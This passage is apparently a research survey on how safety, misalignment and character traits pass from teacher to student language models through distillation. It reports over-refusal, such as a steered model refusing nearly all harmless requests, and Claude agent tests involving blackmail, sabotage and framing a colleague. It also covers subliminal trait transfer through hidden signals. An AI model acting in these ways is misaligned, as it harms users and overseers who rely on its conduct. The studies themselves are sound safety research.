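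Paraphrasing did not remove the signal. Tang and Yen had each untrained student model rewrite all the answers, then trained every student on every version. The harm-avoiding teacher's students stayed more harm-avoiding in all nine combinations, though the gap was 26.5 points in one and 3.7 in another. After Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, about two thirds of the words taken from divergence positions were divergence tokens again, compared with 6 to 12% of randomly chosen words. The rewriting model can also influence the student. When Ministral, the least careful of the three models, rewrote the answers, the Qwen2.5 student became less harm-avoiding than before training, whichever teacher had written the originals.

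Later preference training reduced the difference but did not erase it. Tang and Yen ran DPO on students of the original and harm-accepting teachers, using 5,000 pairs from a general safety dataset. Harm avoidance rose in all of the students, and the difference between the two teachers' students shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. SFT on safe answers to the same prompts instead lowered harm avoidance to under 8% in every case.

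### When the teacher only grades

A disposition can pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. Tang and Yen used on-policy distillation on the same science questions. Averaged over three runs, Qwen2.5 avoided harm in 28.4% of cases after training with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. Granite's figures were 33.4% and 42.5%. These gaps are smaller than with SFT, but the learning rate was also a tenth of that used for SFT.

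For Qwen2.5, the harm-avoiding teacher had almost the same effect as the original teacher, which gave 35.5%. The two teachers' own scores differ by only 5.7 points, which makes this result less surprising.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* provides figures for misalignment, measured as the share of answers that are coherent but harmful or misleading. Its teachers had trained on bad answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The students started from the same original model and trained on harmless prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. The table shows the students' rates:

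| Training | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Teacher's full probabilities on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Training on math problems passed on less misalignment than training on everyday prompts, even though there were over six times as many math problems. Removing the student's own misaligned answers during on-policy distillation made no difference, so the teacher was not merely reinforcing bad answers the student already gave.

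Another experiment separated the teacher's probabilities from the text it scored, using Qwen3-14B. One teacher was misaligned on medical tutoring and one on summaries of sports texts:

| Teacher that supplied the probabilities | Text by the medical tutor | Text by the sports summarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tutor | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summarizer | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The student's misalignment depended almost entirely on which teacher supplied the probabilities, so a developer who checked the text would have learned little about how misaligned the student would become.

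The teacher's probabilities can reveal a trait directly. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, students wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and the researchers removed those that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. The preference still passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The teacher still assigned a probability to the animal's name at every position. Tokens related to the animal were among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were among the original model's. When the researchers trained on only the ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained in same-model pairs.

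### Predicting the shift before training

Developers would like to know how a text will change a student's character before they train on it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how to find one: prompt the model to show a trait, prompt it to suppress the trait, and compare its activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the vector as the difference between the two averages:

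$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppressed}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model show more of the trait, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. To predict the effect of a training set, they compare each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $\hat{y}_i$ that the model would have given itself:

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\langle h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i),\; \frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\rangle$$

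Here $h$ is the average activation over an answer. The larger this projection difference, the more the trait should grow. Like surprisal, it measures how far a text departs from what the model would write, but only in the direction of one trait. Two equally improbable texts can therefore differ in whether they change the student's character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, as expected, answers written in an evil character produced larger differences than merely incorrect advice and led to more evil behaviour after training.

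Subliminal learning may work through similar directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing the teacher's direction from the training data prevented transfer. Hadley and Gultepe partly disagree, because they found such a direction in students whose teachers had a vector added to their activations, but not in students whose teachers were given an instruction.

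Persona vectors can also miss important differences. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless but false answers. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The model became more misaligned when, before training, it had given the wrong answers a lower probability in a choice between each one and the right answer.

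They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent events, using two kinds of text. One came from a model instructed to assert the false version and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, but both kinds had similar persona vector scores. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that a model becomes misaligned by stating what it doesn't believe. Another possible explanation is that text written under an instruction to deceive passes on a disposition to deceive, much as numbers written by a model that loves owls can pass on that love. They removed the instructions before training, but subliminal learning also occurs when the instructions are removed.

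### Improbable tokens or disputed ones

SFT pushes hardest on tokens the student finds improbable, so a disposition might be expected to pass mainly through them. The gradient suggests otherwise when two teachers are compared. Averaged over the tokens a teacher might write at one position, an SFT step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta\left[\pi_T(v) - \pi_S(v)\right]$$

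Suppose two identical students learn from teachers 1 and 2 at the same position. The difference between their updates is

$$\Delta z_v^{(1)} - \Delta z_v^{(2)} = \eta\left[\pi_{1}(v) - \pi_{2}(v)\right]$$

The student's own prediction cancels out in the difference between the two students' updates. If both teachers give a token a probability of 0.90 and the student gives it 0.01, both students get the same strong push toward it. If one teacher gives a token 0.55 and the other 0.45, the students start to separate, however likely the students found that token. This is exact only for the first step on a shared context, because the texts and the students soon diverge. Improbable tokens on which the teachers agree can still change a disposition, but they change it in both students. This may be what happened when the original Qwen3-32B's answers made all three students more careful.

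Number sequences show that a text can carry a strong preference without being very improbable. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), the teachers' sequences had an average loss of 0.410 with the teacher's instruction and 0.516 with the default instruction that the student sees. These are perplexities of about 1.5 and 1.7, both within the usual range for a model's own writing.

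The difference between such log-probabilities is what Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, call the preference gap. For a text $r$ written in reply to prompt $p$, it is

$$G(p, r) = \log \pi(r \mid \text{biased instruction}, p) - \log \pi(r \mid \text{neutral instruction}, p)$$

where the second term is an average over several neutral instructions. On average the gap is positive for text that the biased teacher wrote, but it says little about what any single example will do. Its correlation with the effect of one training step was only 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation with the total shift was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of that increase comes from averaging over groups, but the result fits a signal that is weak in each example and accumulates over many.

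A student can learn to produce the token that expresses a trait even if that token starts out extremely improbable and never appears in training. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the teacher favoured one particular word, and training did not directly make the student more likely to produce it. The word's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to between 0.5 and 0.6. Training had raised the probability of words with similar unembeddings, which raised the favoured word's probability too, much as "Yes" became more likely when DPO trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never".

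No one appears to have measured how probable divergence tokens are for the student. When the student starts as a copy of the model both teachers came from, many of these tokens are probably in near-ties, because a slight change in disposition is most likely to alter the top choice where two tokens were almost equally probable. If a token in a near-tie has a probability of 0.45, $p(1-p)^2$, which governs how much probability an SFT step adds, is 0.136, close to its maximum of 0.148. Some of the same tokens could be much less probable for a student from another model family.

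The answer would show whether the methods that protect a student from improbable text also stop dispositions from passing to it. DFT and entropy weighting would keep much of the weight on near-ties but suppress divergence tokens that conflict with a confident prediction. Researchers could test this by grouping the divergence tokens by the probability the student gives them, then leaving out one group at a time. As a control, they could leave out equally improbable tokens on which the teachers agree.

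## Safety and character that are meant to transfer

Training on a harm-avoiding teacher's answers to science questions can make a student more careful. But students often become less safe while learning a task, and training them directly on a safer model's refusals doesn't always help.

### What students lose while learning a task

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives averages for the models distilled from a stronger reasoning model:

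| Measure | Instruction-tuned models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 52.5% |
| Refusals to judge ordinary moral cases | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Private details disclosed, after examples of declining | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models gave stereotyped answers twice as often but disclosed far less private information. They refused to judge nearly a third of ordinary moral cases, but they were not more inclined to refuse in general. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models.

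Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage grows with the distance between a model's predictions and the baseline's, measured by KL divergence. Their figures support this only partly. On prompts that test for toxicity, a distilled model was slightly further from the baseline than one trained with reinforcement learning (357 compared with 346). But average toxicity rose by 2.6 points in the distilled models, compared with 13.7 in those trained with reinforcement learning.

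The comparison also can't show that distillation removed anything. DeepSeek built the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model on a pretrained mathematics model, not on the instruction-tuned baseline, so this student may never have had the baseline's habits. If so, distillation didn't transfer the value, and the developer still has to teach it. If the student had the value and lost it, the developer has to protect it during training or restore it afterwards. Only testing the same student before distillation can distinguish these cases.

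Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran such a test. Their three students already refused most harmful requests, and so did the larger teachers from the same families. The students trained on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with equal weight on reference answers and on the teacher's probabilities. The researchers formatted the training text either as a chat, with the usual special markers, or as plain text. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests, on the benchmark where distillation in chat format did the most damage:

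| Student | Before training | SFT without a teacher, chat format | Distillation, chat format | Distillation, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

These students started with the value and lost some of it. For Gemma and Qwen, SFT without a teacher did as much damage, so the main cause was probably training on text without refusals, with or without a teacher's probabilities. Training on plain text may do less harm because the tests used the chat format, and what a model learns in one context carries over less to another. Plain text training also improved the students' instruction following less.

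Gemma complied with 51.4% of requests when both the teacher's text and the student's were in chat format, compared with 16.9% when only the teacher's was and 18.3% when only the student's was. These results suggest that the combination matters most, although Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format does.

When later training removes a value from a model, the developer still has the original model with that value. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) uses the original as a teacher for the damaged model. The student trains to match the original's probabilities on harmful requests, and the damaged model's probabilities on its specialist task so that it keeps the new skill.

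A student can also learn its teacher's reasoning without learning to avoid harmful content as the teacher does. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to decide whether a question about demographic groups requires recognizing a real difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but an employer may not consider ethnicity when hiring a programmer. The teacher explained each correct verdict under instructions to avoid harmful content. The student's verdicts improved, but some of its explanations became more harmful. Before training, it said that only qualifications should count in the diocese case, which was wrong but harmless. After training, it gave the right verdict but added that Catholics understand morality better than others.

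The student's earlier answers had avoided the subject and so had needed little restraint, which means the student hadn't necessarily lost any. Pan and colleagues then identified the explanations that had become worse, had the teacher write safer ones, and trained the student on those as well. This reduced the number of such cases by 72.6%, and the finished student's accuracy was 68.8%, up from 39.0% before any training. However, the corrected explanations were for the test questions themselves, so the student may have partly memorized them. Better evidence comes from 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, on which the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

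### A stronger model's refusals as training text

The most direct way to teach refusal is SFT on a safer model's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on answers by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on 3,150 other prompts in ten languages, six of which were absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. Training raised Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which was not significant across repeated runs.

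Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the damage to "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A judge model classed a third of o1-mini's answers this way. When the researchers removed them, the damage shrank or reversed, though the students still got worse at mathematics. A student could learn from such answers to discuss sensitive subjects without learning the judgement that kept the teacher's answers safe.

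Deliberative alignment tries to teach that judgement. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a harmful request and the relevant part of a written safety policy, then reasons about how the policy applies and answers. A filter discards unsafe results, and the student trains on the rest without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with seven teachers of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. They drew the training prompts from a set of 41,000 and tested the models on three benchmarks of harmful requests, many of them written to get around a model's safeguards.

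Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't reliably safer, even when teacher and student came from the same base model. Earlier work had found that the problem grew with the difference in size between teacher and student, but this larger comparison did not confirm that. Small teachers lowered their students' general ability more than larger teachers did, though some produced safer students. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about half.

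The students had also learned to reason about safety, but did not always act on that reasoning. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many students that had failed on the first attempt gave a safe answer more than half the time. Unsafe answers were closer to what the student would have written before training, so these students seem to have fallen back on their earlier behaviour.

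A developer can use this to choose among several answers. Successful attacks fell by 28 to 35% when the chosen answer was the one whose internal representation least resembled the untrained student's. In students that had also had reinforcement learning, they fell by 22 to 48%. Choosing answers this way also lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge.

### Refusal in the student's own words

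A student that already refuses sometimes can supply its own training text. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) instruct the student to refuse harmful requests, keep the answers that a safety filter accepts, and then run SFT on them without the instruction. They justify this by asking which safe text would change the student least. Let $A$ be the set of answers the filter accepts, and $Q$ any distribution over those answers. Then

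$$D(Q \,\|\, \pi_S) = -\log \pi_S(A) + D\big(Q \,\|\, \pi_S(\cdot \mid A)\big)$$

The first term is the smallest change that would make every answer safe. The second is zero only if $Q$ consists of the student's own safe answers, in the proportions in which it would write them. If a student already answers safely 10% of the time, the first term is 2.3. If a teacher always refuses with a sentence that makes up one in a thousand of the student's own safe answers, the second term adds 6.9, so most of the change the student has to make is in wording.

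The instruction that produces the refusals also changes their wording somewhat, so the second term is small in practice but not zero. The first term can be large. It is 11.5 for a student that answers safely once in 100,000 attempts, and the developer would find hardly any safe answers to train on without strong prompting.

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares three sources of training signal, using five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from the same dataset. The first source was text written by a 70-billion-parameter teacher, and the second was the student's own filtered refusals, as in *ThinkSafe*. In the third, the student wrote answers throughout training, and a frozen copy of the student, given an extra safety instruction, scored every token. The third method gave the best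 balance of safety and reasoning ability. Its advantage was largest in the smallest models, at 8.85 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.49 for Qwen3-0.6B. It also held up against attacks that adapt to the model's defences.

This suggests that a student can learn refusal better from its own text than from a stronger model's. But the best method also used full probabilities while the other two used single tokens, and that difference may matter a great deal for refusal. In Qwen3-0.6B, the copy with the safety instruction differed from the student mostly in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model commits to helping or declining. SFT weights those tokens the same as later ones.

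However, the safety of the student depends on how well the extra instruction works. Fu and colleagues measured how often various instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and the rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each of three models, instructions with higher rates produced safer students. They tried only three instructions per model, but chance alone would produce this order in all three models only about once in 200 times.

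*SafeSteer* takes a different approach to making a student its own teacher. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, find the direction in a model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then add it at every position. The altered copy refuses nearly everything, including over 96% of 805 harmless requests. It told one user that cleaning a showerhead was unsafe. The student then writes answers to just 100 harmful requests, and the copy's probabilities count only for a set $S$ of 50 tokens typical of refusals:

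$$L = \sum_{v \in S} \pi_S(v) \log \frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on seven benchmarks, and how often each student refused the harmless requests:

| Student | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
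| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

The students became safer without picking up their teacher's extreme over-refusal, though both Qwen students refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as before. They probably avoided the over-refusal because the teacher scored only answers to harmful requests, and the students could already distinguish those from harmless ones. The harmless requests were plainly harmless, so the refusal rates are weak evidence of how the students would treat innocent questions that merely sound dangerous.

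The loss covers only part of the vocabulary, so it is gentler than ordinary reverse KL. Each term is smallest when the student's probability is 37% of the teacher's, rather than equal to it. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers fell further, to 0.2%, but its general ability dropped 3 points.

*SafeSteer* requires a model that already refuses, and the same is largely true of *ThinkSafe* and of Fu and colleagues' method. All three strengthen an existing disposition rather than transfer a new one from another model. *PolicyAlign* (2026) aims to come closer to transfer by giving the teacher copy a written policy and training the student to follow it without the text. But the copy can only apply a policy it understands, so the student's ability still limits what the method can teach.

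When a teacher model scores the student's own text, its corrections become unreliable after the student has written an unsafe passage, according to *EOPSA* (2026). Similarly, when a student repeats itself, the teacher starts to assign the repetition a high probability.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a separate teacher that was safer than the student but less capable. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had seen safety material throughout its pretraining, which made its refusals unusually durable. During distillation, the student, SmolLM2-1.7B, wrote answers to safety prompts, and SafeLM scored them. The distilled student and an undistilled copy then had the same ordinary safety training. To test whether the safety gains would last, the researchers fine-tuned both on school mathematics, since even harmless training can weaken refusals. The rate of harmful answers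 rose by 5.0 points in the distilled student and by 11.6 in the other. The distilled student averaged 48.2% on general tests, compared with 27.4% for its teacher.

The transfer worked only when the teacher had been safe since pretraining and the student trained on text it wrote itself. But when Shang and colleagues switched to text written by the teacher, they also switched from reverse to forward KL, so the change of text may not explain the whole difference. The method also improved Llama students with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A teacher can evidently pass on its values without being better than its student at anything else.

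### A character from a written constitution

Refusal is a narrow value, and developers also want to shape how a model behaves when nothing is obviously harmful. They use character training for this, and Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) reproduced it with open models in *Open Character Training*. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. Most of the characters are personalities, such as sarcastic or poetic, but three concern values more directly. One puts the flourishing of humanity first, one is loving, and one is secretly malicious.

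In the first of two training stages, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers prompts in character. The student answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then treats the larger model's answers as preferred and the student's as rejected. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Using the student's own answers as the rejected ones should limit squeezing. An added SFT term protects the preferred answers, which the student may find improbable.

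The student trains on a larger model's text in the first stage and only on its own text in the second. The second stage is SFT on 10,000 reflections the student writes about its own character, such as an encyclopedia entry about itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself.

Maiya and colleagues tested how firmly the character held. In one test, they told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. In another, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, out of character, and the trained model had to continue. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 characters had written the continuation. The table gives its F1 score, which is 1 if every guess is right:

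| Student | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Training on its own text made each student more consistent. But this second stage also added training, and no version received the same amount of extra text from the larger model. Maiya and colleagues leave the effect of the text's source to later work.

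These tests mostly measure style. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all decline, but their tones differ enough for a classifier to tell them apart. In another test, each model chose which of two traits to show, such as "pedantic" or "supportive". After training on the loving constitution, the average correlation between the three students' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 to 0.87, which shows a broad change in their preferences about style. None of the tests measured whether the model that puts human flourishing first would give up anything to protect it.

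### Reasons and unfamiliar cases

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used tests with more at stake. Claude acts as an agent that can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a colleague for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after SFT on different texts:

| Training text | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
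| Similar dilemmas, in which Claude makes the right choice | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | 3% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, without the final rewrite | 19% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |

The second row used Claude's ordinary answers, filtered to keep only good choices. For the third, Claude wrote its answers under an instruction to think about its role and respect human decisions, and the researchers removed that instruction before training. Examples of good conduct in the model's own default words therefore taught it little. They were probable enough, but many ignored the temptation and so gave no reason to resist it. The third row's effect may not come from the reasons alone, since the instruction also asked for openness and deference to people, which could have changed the conduct in the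 examples too.

Training on advice gives the best evidence of transfer to new cases. In the training conversations the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, while in the tests Claude has to act. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved more than later models in situations far from its training.

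Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved seemingly unrelated behaviour and made it harder to make models harmful through adversarial prompts or further fine-tuning.

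Neither company was teaching a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Claude could already follow the reasons in its training text, but a student with a few billion parameters might not be able to. Such a student could learn to recite a principle and still act on its old preference, as some of Pathmanathan and Huang's students did. The studies that compare text written by a teacher with text written by the student measure refusal, so it isn't known which is better for teaching values that conflict in less obvious ways.

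Teaching one value can also change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, using either DPO or SFT. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model's choices agree with some other value at a rate $a$ before training and $a'$ after it, the effect on that value is

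$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

Suppose a model makes the cautious choice 60% of the time. If training it to be honest raises this to 70%, the effect is 0.25, and if training lowers it to 45%, the effect is −0.25.

Training consistently moved the models towards the value they were taught, even in these new conflicts. But the similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether teaching one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's activations when it acts on each value, as is done with persona vectors, predicted this better, with a correlation of 0.45. A developer who trains a small model to be careful can therefore use its activations, rather than the wording of the constitution, to roughly predict the side effects.
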